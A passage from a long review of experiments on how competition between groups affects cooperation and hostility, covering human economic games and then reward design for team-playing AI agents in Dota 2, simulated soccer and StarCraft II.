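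According to Eckel and colleagues, purely selfish players should give nothing even when their group is at risk. If everyone is selfish, nobody will give in the second block either, so the survivors will earn 50 units a round, the same as those who were removed. Real players probably did not expect that, although the researchers did not ask them. The survivors gave 62% of their money in the second block and earned about 81 units a round, so survival was worth about 310 units over ten rounds. Giving everything in the first block instead of nothing cost a player 250 units. A selfish player who thought her own gifts would decide whether the group survived, and who correctly predicted giving in the second block, could have come out ahead by giving everything.

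That calculation overstates a selfish player's incentive to contribute, because one member's contributions rarely decide a group's rank. Still, it shows that survival was worth money. The experiment had no condition in which groups faced removal for missing a fixed total without competing against other groups, so the results cannot separate the effect of competition between groups from the effect of members having something to lose together.

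In the second block the survivors no longer faced any threat, and their contributions fell from 85% of their money to 28%. By the final round, no treatment differed significantly from any other. The survivors' early lead may also be partly due to selection, since the groups that had given least were no longer there to lower the average. The players showed no sign of a lasting preference for helping their group, though ten rounds in a laboratory are a poor substitute for years of war.

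### Comparison without money

If rivalry alone increases cooperation, people should contribute more even when winning earns them no money. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, tested this with 216 students in Erfurt, Germany. Each group was blue or green, had a partner group of the other colour and stayed together for 20 rounds. Neither group's choices affected the other's earnings. After each round, players in two of the four conditions saw only their own group's average contribution, while players in the other two also saw the partner group's average.

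| Group size and return per token | Tokens given (of 12), own group's average shown | Both groups' averages shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 0.7 | 3.98 | 5.52 |
| 4 players, 0.4 | 2.73 | 4.07 |

Players gave about 40% more when they could compare their group's average with the other group's. First-round contributions did not differ significantly, but contributions held up better afterwards among players who saw the comparison. In the groups of three, players who saw both averages gave 5.49 tokens in the first ten rounds and 5.56 in the last ten, whereas contributions from those who saw only their own group's average fell from 4.47 to 3.49.

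Böhm and Rockenbach also estimated how players responded to what their teammates and the rival group gave. A player who had given one token more than her teammates cut her next contribution by about 0.67 tokens. If her group was one token behind the other, she raised it by about 0.28. Someone who had given two tokens more than her teammates, in a group two tokens behind, would therefore cut her next contribution by about 0.8 tokens instead of 1.3. Players responded more strongly to their teammates than to the rival group, and the comparison between groups slowed the usual decline in contributions without stopping it.

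They conclude that people want their group to be ahead, but their estimates would be much the same if people instead treated the other group's average as a guide to how much is normal to give. Members gave more when their group was behind and less when it was ahead, cutting their contributions by about 0.15 tokens for each token of the lead. They reacted more strongly to being behind, so contributions ended up higher on balance.

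In *Unity Through Rivalry* (2026), Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen had 94 people in Nice play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Two cooperators earned 32 points each and two defectors earned 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing with the same partner. In the tournament condition, each pair competed against another pair playing at the same time, and the pair with more total points won. The players learned whether they had won, lost or tied, and knew there was no prize for winning.

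The tournament raised cooperation in the opening round with a new partner from 38.7% to 54.9%. Over all rounds the difference was smaller, 36.2% with the tournament and 31.4% without it, and not statistically significant. As in Erfurt, the gap grew over time, and the two conditions were close in the first quarter of the session. In the last quarter, opening-round cooperation was 57.4% with the tournament and 35.7% without it, and the difference over all rounds had become significant too. Stringhi and his colleagues estimate that the tournament moved players from always defecting to a strategy called Grim, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. They explain this with a model in which people get a small pleasure from winning, enough to lead those who were already close to cooperating to do so.

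These results call for caution because the researchers ran only three sessions of each condition. People within a session kept meeting one another, so a few stubborn defectors could have lowered cooperation throughout it, yet the statistical tests treat participants, not sessions, as independent. The contest also gave people an odd incentive to cooperate. Two cooperators bring their pair 64 points and a defector and a cooperator bring it 62, so exploiting one's partner barely reduced the team's total.

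The unpaid contests had much smaller effects than the paid ones. Puurtinen and Mappes's contest raised giving by about 41 percentage points of the endowment, and the threat of removal for groups in Valencia raised it by 57. Seeing another group's average raised it by 11 to 13 points in Erfurt. Ranking groups without removal in Valencia raised it by 7 points, which was not significant, perhaps because players learned the ranking only once, at the end of the block.

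### A threshold without a rival

A contest for a prize gives a group both an opponent and a threshold, a total it must pass to win something extra. Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, separated the two in four online studies with 2,828 participants. Each participant, in a group of ten, decided once how many of 30 units, worth a cent each, to give to a shared pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so each unit given returned 0.2 units to every member.

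Some groups played only this game. Others could win 10 units per member by giving more than a rival group, which would then get no prize. A third set could win the same prize by giving more than some other group had given earlier, without affecting that group's earnings. From the second study on, a fourth set had to beat a randomly chosen number, with no other group involved.

| Share of endowment given | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
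|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 52% | 54% | 59% | 58% |
| Beat a rival group | 65% | 72% | 74% | 71% |
| Beat another group's past total | 70% | 75% | 69% | 72% |
| Beat a random number | – | 71% | 72% | 72% |

All the thresholds raised giving by similar amounts, and competing against a rival group did not raise it further. In the second study, the players with a prize to win had also learned that a typical threshold was about 200 units out of a possible 300, so the figure might have suggested how much to give. In the third study, the experimenters told the players without a prize that groups typically gave 200, but those with a prize still gave more. In the fourth, they replaced the prize money with the label "gold-star contributor", and the results hardly changed.

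Jordan and colleagues found no difference between the contest and the other thresholds, though their four studies combined had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about five percentage points. A separate analysis gave odds of about 18 to 1 that the contest had no extra effect. A rival might still add two or three points, but it could not account for most of the rise of around 14.

Jordan and colleagues say that a threshold gives people a selfish reason to contribute, because a gift may win the prize. This can explain only part of the increase. A gift of 5 units costs the giver 4, so it would pay if it won her a prize of 10. But the average gift in the threshold conditions was about 21 units, which cost around 17, so the giver would have lost money even if she was certain her gift would decide the outcome. The prize was worth 100 units to the whole group, so a player who cared a little about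 her teammates had a better reason to give. In the fourth study there was no money to win, so people must also have liked reaching a goal together, or being known as a group that had.

Puurtinen and Mappes's experiment doesn't really belong on Jordan and colleagues' list of earlier studies that confound competition with thresholds. The payment between its groups grew smoothly with the gap in earnings, with no jump when one group overtook the other. The broader objection still applies, because the contest doubled what a contribution returned to every member of the group.

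In *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, a commentary with the same main title as the article it criticises, Majolo and Romero (2018) argue that separating competition from thresholds is artificial. In nature, they say, every competition has a threshold, because the opponent's strength sets the level one has to beat. A red deer stag's chances of mating, for example, depend on the size of his antlers relative to his rivals', not on their absolute size. If competition and thresholds always occurred together, evolution could not have made people more sensitive to one than to the other. Majolo and Romero also insist that experiments on competition must include a reward to be realistic, because animals fight over things they would not otherwise get.

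Majolo and Romero make a good case that rivalry mattered in evolution, but their argument does not show that the experiments are evidence for it. They accept that thresholds raise cooperation and that some thresholds have nothing to do with competition, giving the example of an animal that is safe from large predators if it sleeps high enough in a tree. If people respond alike to a rival group and to a random number, the response could have evolved through war or through problems without a rival, such as hunting large game together or surviving a drought, and the contest experiments cannot show which.

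Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *The effect of intergroup competition outcome on ingroup cooperation*, men in a threshold game against a rival group gave more in the second round than in the first, whether they had won or lost. The researchers suggest that winners were defending their status and losers were trying to regain it. The game had both a threshold and a rival, so either could have caused the increase.

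There seems to be no pooled estimate of the effect of contests between groups on cooperation. The nearest thing is *Institutions and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet of six decades of Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods experiments. They find that people cooperate more when their interests conflict less, and that rewards, punishments and the chance to talk help most. A paid contest reduces the conflict of interest inside each group, so on this evidence it should raise giving even if nobody in the group cares about the rivals.

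Most of the effect of rivalry in these games therefore seems to come from how it changes the payoff from giving, for the giver and her teammates. Rivalry by itself may still help to keep cooperation going, even if it does little to start it. Jordan and colleagues' participants decided only once, but in Erfurt and Nice the effect of an unpaid comparison was small or absent at first and grew as cooperation declined among players without one. Testing this would require a long repeated game in which some groups compare themselves with another group and others with a computer-generated number. However, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, conclude from models and an experiment in Papua New Guinea that competition between groups does not reliably support cooperation on its own.

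Competing against a rival group raised cooperation no more than a random threshold did, but it lowered people's regard for outsiders more than the other thresholds did. Jordan and colleagues asked participants how happy they would be if a member of their own group, or of another group, won or lost money in a future study. They measured regard as happiness at a win minus happiness at a loss. Regard for teammates rose from 0.35 without a prize to about 0.40 under every kind of threshold. Regard for outsiders was 0.17 without a prize, 0.16 with a random threshold, 0.13 with another group's past total and 0.07 after a contest. Average regard for outsiders was still above zero after a contest, so people on the whole preferred outsiders to win money rather than lose it.

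## Human games that separate helping one's group from harming another

Jordan and colleagues measured regard for outsiders by asking people how they would feel, and people can report a feeling without giving anything up. The choices people make with real money should be better evidence.

In contests such as the Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma, the same payment could come from loyalty to one's own group or hostility toward the other, as Weisel and Böhm point out. Parochial altruism theory claims that people have both motives, so a game that can't distinguish them is a poor test of it.

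### A harmless way to help

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, separated these motives by adding another pool to the intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player can keep her money, pay into a pool that helps her teammates without affecting the rivals, or pay into a pool that helps her teammates just as much and also takes money from the rivals. The new game is called the "intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma–maximizing difference" game because the harmful pool creates the largest gap between the two groups.

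The exact payments vary between experiments. In the version that Mifune (2022), in *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression*, used with Japanese students, the experimenter doubles whatever goes into either pool and shares it equally among the giver's group. Money in the harmful pool also costs the rivals, between them, as much as the giver paid in. With five players on each side, 100 yen has these effects:

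| What the player does with 100 yen | Player | Each of 4 teammates | Each of 5 rivals | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | +100 | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Pays into the harmless pool | +40 | +40 | 0 | +200 |
| Pays into the harmful pool | +40 | +40 | −20 | +100 |

Paying into either pool leaves the player 60 yen worse off than keeping the money, so a purely selfish player pays into neither. A player who wants to help her team without hurting anyone can now do so, which means that keeping the money can no longer be mistaken for kindness toward the rivals.

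Suppose a player values a yen for a teammate at half a yen for herself. Investing 100 yen costs her 60 and gives her four teammates a total of 160, which is worth 80 to her, for a net gain of 20 by her own valuation. If she gives no weight to the rivals' money, the two pools are equally good to her. If she values a rival's yen at a tenth of her own, the harmful pool, which takes 100 yen from the rivals, is worth only 10 to her, and she chooses the harmless one. If she would pay a tenth of a yen to see a rival lose one, the harmful pool is worth 30 and she chooses that.

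If only the harmful pool had been available, a player with any of these attitudes would have contributed to it. Adding the other pool distinguishes the attitudes, though it can't fully separate hatred from competitiveness, because a player who bears the rivals no ill will but wants her group to be as far ahead as possible will also choose the harmful pool.

Weisel and Böhm report that players in Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv's experiment contributed about 30% of their money to the harmful pool when it was the only one, and about 6% when they could also help their own group without harming the other. Total contributions went up, so at least a quarter of the money must have gone into the harmless pool. The increase also suggests that some players had held back when only the harmful pool was available because they did not want to hurt the other group. In a later experiment, groups first built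 up a history of conflict by playing several rounds with only the harmful pool. Players still preferred the harmless pool when it became available.

### Describing harm as a gain for the group

In Choi and Bowles's simulation of war and altruism, the winners' children take over the losers' land. Mifune argued that the maximizing-difference game leaves out this kind of benefit, because its instructions describe harm to the rivals without suggesting that one's own group gains from it. If people evolved to attack others when their group would gain, they may not attack unless they can see the gain.

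He therefore described the harmful pool differently to half of his students. Under the usual wording, if a player invested 100 yen, the experimenter gave 40 yen to each member of her group and deducted 20 yen from each rival. Under the new wording, the experimenter gave each member of her group 20 yen, and another 20 yen came from the rivals. The payoffs were identical, and the instructions never used the word "steal". He ran the experiment with 73 students at Kochi University of Technology and then again with 103. Each student had 600 yen and made one decision.

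| Average use of 600 yen | Kept | Harmless pool | Harmful pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, usual wording | 414 | 141 | 46 |
| First experiment, money moves between groups | 381 | 156 | 64 |
| Second experiment, usual wording | 380 | 119 | 101 |
| Second experiment, money moves between groups | 322 | 197 | 81 |

Mifune's strong prediction was that students who read the new wording would put more into the harmful pool than into the harmless one. In both experiments, they put more into the harmless pool. The weak prediction was that they would put more into the harmful pool than students who read the usual wording. They put in 18 yen more in the first experiment and 20 yen less in the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. The new wording's only significant effect on behaviour was to raise contributions to the harmless pool in the second experiment.

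Neither of these small experiments could reliably have detected an effect on the harmful pool smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Their combined estimate was only 0.04 standard deviations, though, so any real effect is probably small. Mifune also notes that the new wording may have made the harmful pool look bad, which would have discouraged students from using it.

In the second experiment, students who read the usual wording gave almost as much to the harmful pool as to the harmless one, as people would if they cared about their teammates and were indifferent to the rivals. The preference for avoiding harm is therefore less uniform than the 6% in the original experiment suggests.

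The game also has a limitation that rewording it cannot remove. The harmless pool earns the group as much as the harmful one, so the group never earns more by harming its rivals. Outside the game, a group that raids its neighbours for cattle may have no peaceful way to get as many. Mifune's results are good evidence that people don't harm outsiders for its own sake, but they don't show that people would hold back if harming outsiders earned their group more.

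### Rivals with a history

Students whom a computer has just sorted into groups have no reason to hate the other groups. Weisel and Böhm therefore recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs and put them into groups of three fans of the same club. Each group faced other fans of its own club, fans of an ordinary competitor or fans of a bitter local rival, such as Schalke 04 for Borussia Dortmund. Each fan decided what to do with €40, though the experimenters drew only six fans to be paid according to their decisions. A second study repeated the experiment with supporters of political parties.

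Some participants played the version in which they could express hostility only by withholding help that would have cost them nothing extra. People withheld help more often when the enmity between their groups was stronger, but they were no more willing to do active harm. They were generally reluctant to harm the other group, except in a conflict between groups with opposing moral convictions.

Böhm and colleagues studied some of the same rivalries, but they wanted to measure people's dispositions as well as their behaviour. In five studies with 1,121 people, they tested two assumptions the theory needs. The first is that concern for other individuals and bias toward one's own group are separate preferences. The second is that each independently helps predict who will harm outsiders. They also tested Choi and Bowles's predictions that conflict makes people more altruistic and more parochial.

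Participants made six decisions that divided money between themselves and another person, which measured generosity. In another six, their own pay was fixed and they divided money between a member of their own group and a member of a rival group. A "universalist" treats the insider and the outsider alike. A "weakly parochial" person gets as much as possible for the insider and ignores what happens to the outsider. A "strongly parochial" person harms the outsider, even leaving the insider with less in order to put the outsider further behind.

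Most of the 2,156 measurements fell into four types:

| | Selfish | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Treats insiders and outsiders alike | 8% | 43% |
| Favours insiders, disregards outsiders | 29% | 14% |

All other combinations make up the remaining 6%, so strongly parochial people were rare. Generous people were mostly even-handed, while selfish people mostly favoured their own group, even though they gained nothing by it in these decisions.

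The two measures were moderately correlated in the German and American samples, with coefficients between 0.43 and 0.62. Böhm and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that the preferences are separate, since many people scored high on one measure but not the other. Among the Nyangatom in Ethiopia, the two measures were not correlated.

To test the other assumption, they had 193 supporters of Dortmund and Schalke play the ordinary contest, with ten tokens worth a euro each. Fans who were 20 points more generous gave about 1.6 more tokens, and fans who were 20 points more biased toward their own side gave about 1.2 more. Both preferences mattered, but together with age and gender they explained only 12% of the variation in giving.

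A group of 425 supporters of the Democratic and Republican parties then played the maximizing-difference game. Generous people gave more to both pools, but generosity was about four times as strongly related to giving to the harmless pool as to the harmful one. People who were more biased toward their own party gave more to the harmful pool and less to the harmless one.

The two predictions about the effects of conflict had less support, because each held in only one of the two places where Böhm and colleagues tested them, Ethiopia and the United States. In Ethiopia, 54% of the Nyangatom men living near the hostile border had fought in the previous six months, compared with 16% of those living inland. The border group was more generous by 0.4 standard deviations. Almost all the men, 100 of 111 across both areas, were weakly parochial toward the enemy group. They showed disregard for the enemy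 but seldom a wish to harm them at their own side's expense, even though most Nyangatom have been directly affected by the fighting, often through the death or injury of a relative. Because nearly all the men fell into the same category, the study had little chance of finding a difference in parochialism between the two areas. Böhm and colleagues also suggest that the men living inland may have felt the conflict just as strongly.

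Their American study asked 236 people to rank five divides, such as Republicans and Democrats or meat-eaters and non-meat-eaters, by how much conflict they saw. Participants were only 0.14 standard deviations more parochial across the divide they ranked highest than across the one they ranked lowest. Choi and Bowles's agents are hostile either to all other groups or to none, so their model cannot represent a person who is tolerant of vegetarians and hostile to Republicans. Generosity was generally higher in the samples that had seen less violence, although this comparison is rough because the Nyangatom used a version of the measure with pictures of coins.

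### Giving, taking and destroying in two Colombian communities

*Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (Ross and Pisor, 2025) describes three games that 230 residents of two rural communities in western Colombia played with photographs of nearly every adult in their own community. Afrocolombians live there alongside the Emberá, an Indigenous people, and many residents of both groups are there because guerrillas and paramilitaries drove them from their homes.

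| Game | What a player does | Bias by ethnic group |
|---|---|---|
| Giving | Places 1,000-peso coins on photographs or keeps them | Both peoples favoured their own, in both communities |
| Taking | Takes or leaves a 500-peso coin on each photograph | Inland, both peoples took more from the other; on the coast, only the Emberá did |
| Reduction | Pays 1,000 pesos to remove 4,000 from someone | None in either community |

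The taking game measures disregard, because the player may simply want the money, while the reduction game measures harm, because the player pays to make someone worse off and gets nothing back. Such harm was rare and unrelated to ethnic group. Coastal players spent an average of 16% of their money on it and inland players 9%, and more than half spent nothing, so the game may have missed a weak bias.

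Ross and Pisor attribute the difference in taking to beliefs about who was poor. Afrocolombian households in both communities had about 3.7 times the wealth of Emberá households. On the coast, where the Emberá live beside a landfill, everyone knew about this gap, and some Afrocolombians said they had left coins for Indigenous people because of their need. The inland community is near a more prosperous Emberá reserve, and many Afrocolombians there assumed that their Emberá neighbours were just as well off. They shared less food and money with the Emberá and took more of their coins. The Emberá said they had taken coins from people who "don't cooperate with you when you ask for help".

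This explanation is plausible, but Ross and Pisor did not measure each player's beliefs about the other people's wealth. They learned of the inland Afrocolombians' view through informal conversations. Other differences between the communities could also matter. Afrocolombians make up 84% of the coastal district but only 14% of the inland one, where the Emberá make up 34%, and other research links hostility to groups being similar in size. Ross and Pisor describe exploitation of outsiders at only one of the two sites. That is true of the Afrocolombians, but the coastal Emberá also took more from the other group, which they had good reason to think could better afford the loss.

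### Favouritism without a contest

None of the Colombian games set one group against the other, yet people gave more to their own group in every case. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled many such comparisons and found that people cooperate more with insiders than with outsiders by 0.32 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, someone dealing with an insider is more cooperative than someone dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time. They attribute this modest bias to favouring insiders rather than disparaging outsiders.

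The bias depends on what people can expect in return. It was 0.19 standard deviations in games where one person simply gives money to another and 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player's earnings depend on the other's choice. It was also larger when both players knew each other's group than when only one did. This pattern fits bounded generalized reciprocity, the theory Mifune favours, which holds that people expect favours to circulate within their group and help insiders to keep a good name. Outsiders aren't part of this exchange, so people have no reason to help or attack them. The theory can explain the bias without assuming a rival group or a history of war.

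All of these studies sort people into only two categories, the in-group and the out-group. Houf and Schwieren (2026), in *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, added people in between, comparable to colleagues from another department of the same company. Their 376 participants came from two German universities. Each joined a small group of people from the same university who preferred the same painter, Klee or Kandinsky, and the group did a short task together.

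Participants then distributed coins in private. In each round, a participant silently chose one of the cups on the screen, each of which stood for a person from a different group. She then rolled a die, and her choice and the roll together determined which cup should get the coin. Nobody else could see her choice or the roll, so she could put the coin wherever she liked. An honest participant with three cups would put about ten coins in each over 30 rounds.

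| What the middle person shared with the participant | Own group | Middle person | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite painter and university | 11.8 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| University only | 12.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Favourite painter only | 11.8 | 9.0 | 9.3 |

Houf and Schwieren conclude that people treat a middle group neutrally if it shares enough with them, but treat it like any other out-group if it shares only one thing. The evidence for such a threshold is thin, because the middle person's share varied by less than one coin in 30 and the regression found no significant difference among the middle groups. The evidence that people make finer distinctions with experience is somewhat stronger. When a middle person who shared both features was included from the start, participants at first gave that person and the outsider about nine coins each. After rereading the instructions, they gave the middle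 person 9.9 and the outsider 8.7.

The experiment used a fixed number of coins, so every extra coin for the participant's own group had to come from somebody else. The outsider's loss therefore isn't a sign of hostility, since people with no wish to hurt anyone can still leave outsiders worse off when resources are limited. Some participants said in interviews that they obeyed the die when it favoured their group, but sometimes rebelled after several coins in a row had gone to the out-group.

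### When cooperation turns to harm

People who cooperate within their group most often neglect outsiders rather than harm them, especially when they expect favours only from insiders. They harm outsiders when the rules offer no other way to help their own group, as in the ordinary contest between groups, and sometimes when they see the other group as morally wrong.

Fear of attack also seems to make people more willing to harm another group. Mifune cites an experiment by Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk in which people invested more in the harmful pool when it could prevent an attack by the other group. He also points out that, in another study, a set of instructions that did raise aggression mentioned defending one's group. This fits Rusch's finding that soldiers make sacrifices for their comrades more often in defence than in attack. People who would not otherwise pay to hurt another group may do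 so if they expect it to attack first, and both groups can hold that belief.

People can also be generous to their own group without harming outsiders. Coastal Afrocolombians gave more to their own people but were at least as willing to leave coins for the Emberá, whose need was obvious. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017), in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, found that people cooperate more with both insiders and outsiders when their reputation is at stake. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* (2015) reports that people became less inclined to harm the other group when they could help it.

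The evidence is much weaker on whether competition itself makes people harsher. The maximizing-difference game always includes a rival group, so it can't show how people would have treated the same group without a contest. Jordan and colleagues made that comparison, but only for feelings. In people, competition between groups can produce cooperation without harm, and whether they harm the other group depends largely on what else the situation allows them to do.

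## Dota 2, soccer and StarCraft agents: team contests and who gets the reward

Experimenters have to infer how much people care about their teammates and rivals from the choices they make. With artificial agents, researchers set this themselves by deciding how many points an agent gets when it succeeds, when a teammate succeeds and when a rival fails. Three projects published between 2019 and 2024 trained agents to play or fight in teams, and each divided the points among teammates differently. Their reward rules help to answer whether teammates cooperate because they have a rival or because they share a reward.

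### Team spirit in Dota 2

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one character, called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 after OpenAI had trained it for ten months. Each of its five heroes was played by a copy of the same neural network. The network learned by playing 80% of its games against itself and the rest against its own earlier versions.

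During training, heroes earned points for things that good players try to do. A hero got 0.006 points for each unit of gold it gained, for instance, and lost a point when it died. The training program then mixed each hero's points with those of its team. If ρ<sub>i</sub> is the number of points hero i earned and ρ̄ is the average for its team, the hero's reward is

(1 − τ)ρ<sub>i</sub> + τρ̄.

Berner and colleagues call τ "team spirit". At 0, each hero keeps its own points, and at 1, all five receive the average.

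Suppose a hero leaves 167 units of gold, worth 1 point, so that a teammate can collect 500 units, worth 3. The team gains 2 points, which raises its average by 0.4. If τ is the weight on the team's average, the hero's reward changes by −(1 − τ) + 0.4τ, or 1.4τ − 1, which is positive only if τ is above about 0.71. At 0.5 the hero loses 0.3 points by helping, and at 0.8 it gains 0.12. The choice is therefore a social dilemma only when τ is below 0.71, because above that helping also raises the hero's own reward and the team only has to coordinate.

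The threshold applies only to points that go to individual heroes. Whatever the value of τ, every hero gets the full 5 points for winning the game and the full points for destroying enemy buildings, so the heroes had some interests in common from the start. Even a hero with no team spirit would gain by giving up 1 point from gold if this brought down a first tower, which is worth 2.25 points to each member of its team.

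OpenAI began training at a team spirit of 0.3, where the sacrifice in the example would not increase the hero's reward. It started low because a higher team spirit makes each hero's reward noisier. At a team spirit of 1, a hero that does something useful gets a fifth of the points for it, mixed with a fifth of the points for whatever its four teammates did at the same time. Early in training, all five heroes act almost at random, so it is hard for the algorithm to link a reward to the action that earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. With a low team spirit, a hero's reward depends mostly on its own actions, so it learns the basics of fighting sooner.

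OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during the main run. In a repeat run with a simpler schedule, they raised it to 0.8 after about two weeks, and the new agent matched the old one before the planned increase to 1. Smaller experiments compared fixed values early in training. A team spirit of 0 was best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 was best at moderate skill. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later on, because the goal is for the team to win, but these experiments ended too early to test this.

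Sharing rewards among teammates may sometimes make them less noisy. Divine Rapier, a valuable weapon, falls to the ground when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up. In the repeated run, agents got worse once they began to use it. Berner and colleagues suspect that an item which changes hands like this makes rewards erratic. The weapon caused no such trouble in the original run, perhaps because OpenAI introduced it only after team spirit had reached 1, when teammates shared all rewards equally.

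The sacrifice in the example went from a loss to a gain because team spirit rose. The rival team can't explain the change, since it was present throughout both runs. But the experiments measured skill, not how often heroes made sacrifices, so they don't show how much the heroes' treatment of one another changed.

### What an opponent's loss was worth

Berner and colleagues made a further change to the reward. Since only one team can win, they subtracted the average of the enemies' rewards from each hero's own. If ē is that average, the full reward is

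(1 − τ)ρ<sub>i</sub> + τρ̄ − ē.

An enemy's death costs that enemy 1 point, so it lowers the enemy average by 0.2 and adds 0.2 to the reward of every hero on the other side, including one at the far end of the map who had nothing to do with it. The weights work out as follows:

| Team spirit | Weight on own points | Weight on each teammate's points | Weight on each enemy's points | Teammate's gain that repays giving up 1 point | Enemy's loss that repays giving up 1 point |
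|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.20 | none is enough | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 1 | 1 |

When team spirit is below 1, a hero gets more reward for taking a point from an enemy than for giving one to a teammate. At 0.3, where training began, it gets more than three times as much. This corresponds to a negative γ in Böhm and colleagues' model of a person's satisfaction, which means paying to harm outsiders. People seldom did that when they could help their group without harming outsiders.

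OpenAI Five is poor evidence that competition breeds hostility, because its designers built the hostility into the reward before the first game. The same network played both sides, so it could not come to favour one particular team. It learned to help whichever heroes were on its side and harm the others. Winning the game also required harming opponents.

The subtraction could encourage sacrifice for teammates, but only when the sacrifice also lowers the enemies' reward. In the gold example, the hero's choice doesn't affect the enemies' points, so ē is the same either way and the threshold stays at 0.71. If helping the teammate also lowered the enemies' total reward by 2 points, each hero on the helper's team would gain another 0.4, and the sacrifice would increase the helper's own reward once team spirit was above about 0.43. In such cases, a rival team can partly replace a shared reward,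 as the contest payment did in the public goods game.

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment that rewarded only winning and losing, so all five teammates received identical rewards. The agents learned much more slowly but could still consistently beat a program with hand-written rules. They played less effectively early in a game but had learned to coordinate fights later on. They learned this teamwork without any points for gold or kills, but they had both a shared reward and an opposing team, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

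### Passing in simulated soccer

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) attribute more of their agents' coordination to competition. They built a simulated two-against-two soccer game in which players had simple bodies that could accelerate, turn and jump. Each match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds. They trained 32 agents, each with its own network, and drew four at random for every match, so an agent's teammate in one match could be its opponent in the next.

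Each agent's reward had four parts: scoring a goal, conceding one, running toward the ball, and the ball's speed toward the opponents' goal. None of them rewarded passing. Both teammates received the same reward for goals and for the ball's movement. Only the reward for running toward the ball was individual, and two teammates who both chase the ball will get in each other's way.

An agent could give each part a different weight, and the researchers left the choice of weights to population-based training, which works like selective breeding:

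1. Each agent learns from its matches, using its own weights to add up the four rewards.
2. The results update the agent's rating, as in chess.
3. If an agent's rating gives it less than a 47% chance of beating another agent picked for comparison, it takes over that agent's network and settings.
4. The program makes random changes to the copied settings, which include the reward weights and how far ahead the agent looks for each kind of reward.

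An agent whose reward puts too much weight on chasing the ball will tend to lose, and its reward weights will die out. Because only match results determine which weights survive, the weights can move toward whatever wins, even though the designers never specified good teamwork.

The weight on running toward the ball soon fell relative to the other rewards. Agents also came to give weight to that reward only over the near future, but to goals over a longer and longer period. The penalty for conceding a goal fell almost to zero at first and rose again near the end of training, so the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend.

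Liu and colleagues measured cooperation in several ways because there was no single cooperative act to count. Early in training, teammates crowded around the ball. Later they ran at it less directly and spent more time at least 5 metres apart. The total number of passes hardly changed, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance.

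The researchers also tested whether an agent took its teammate into account. They replaced the teammate's position in the agent's observations with ten other possible positions and calculated how much the agent's choice of action changed. They did the same for each opponent and for the ball. The ball's position mattered most throughout training. After about 5 billion steps, the teammate's position grew in importance and mattered more than either opponent's. The opponents' positions became more important later.

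They also tested a situation in which passing was clearly a good idea. One player had the ball and faced two opponents, with a teammate waiting to the left or right. After 5 billion steps, the player always tried to dribble past the opponents. By 80 billion steps, it looked for a pass and chose its direction according to where the teammate was. In one case the teammate passed the ball back, as human players do to get around a defender.

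This is good evidence that the agents learned to work together, but Liu and colleagues never trained them without opponents, so they can't say how much of the cooperation came from competition. The opponents made passing useful, since two players facing an empty goal could just dribble the ball in. Training also used the results of matches against them to select the reward weights. But the teammates' common interest came from the reward for goals, which they would have shared even without opponents.

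Part of the improvement may also have come from players giving up less reward when they stayed back to receive a pass. A player who stays back misses the reward for running toward the ball, and that loss shrank as selection reduced the reward's weight. A social dilemma, where each agent's main reward conflicts with the group's, is a harder test of choosing reward functions by group success.

A team can win more matches without playing better. Liu and colleagues judged their agents against three teams from earlier training. The first won or drew 60% of its matches against the second, the second 71% against the third, and the third 65% against the first. Selecting agents by match results can favor habits that beat the current opponents but would fail against others.

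### StarCraft units that earn their own rewards

Teammates facing a common enemy can fail to cooperate when each is rewarded separately, as in a setting built for *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The setting is based on a standard test in the war game StarCraft II, in which ten units (seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac) fight twelve controlled by the game's own program (eight Marines, three Marauders and a Medivac). The usual version of the test gives all ten units the same reward for the damage they do together.

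Li and colleagues gave each unit its own reward. At every step, a unit is rewarded for the health and shields it takes from enemies, and it is penalized if it dies. This rewards units directly for hurting the enemy but gives them no reason to protect one another. A Marine that draws enemy fire so that two others can shoot safely gets no credit for their damage and risks the penalty. The Medivac, which heals other units and has no weapon, gets no reward however well it does its job, so its best selfish policy is to stay out of danger.

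Their remedy, Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, changes how the agents learn from these rewards. Each update moves an agent's network in the direction

g<sub>team</sub> + λ(g<sub>own</sub> + c).

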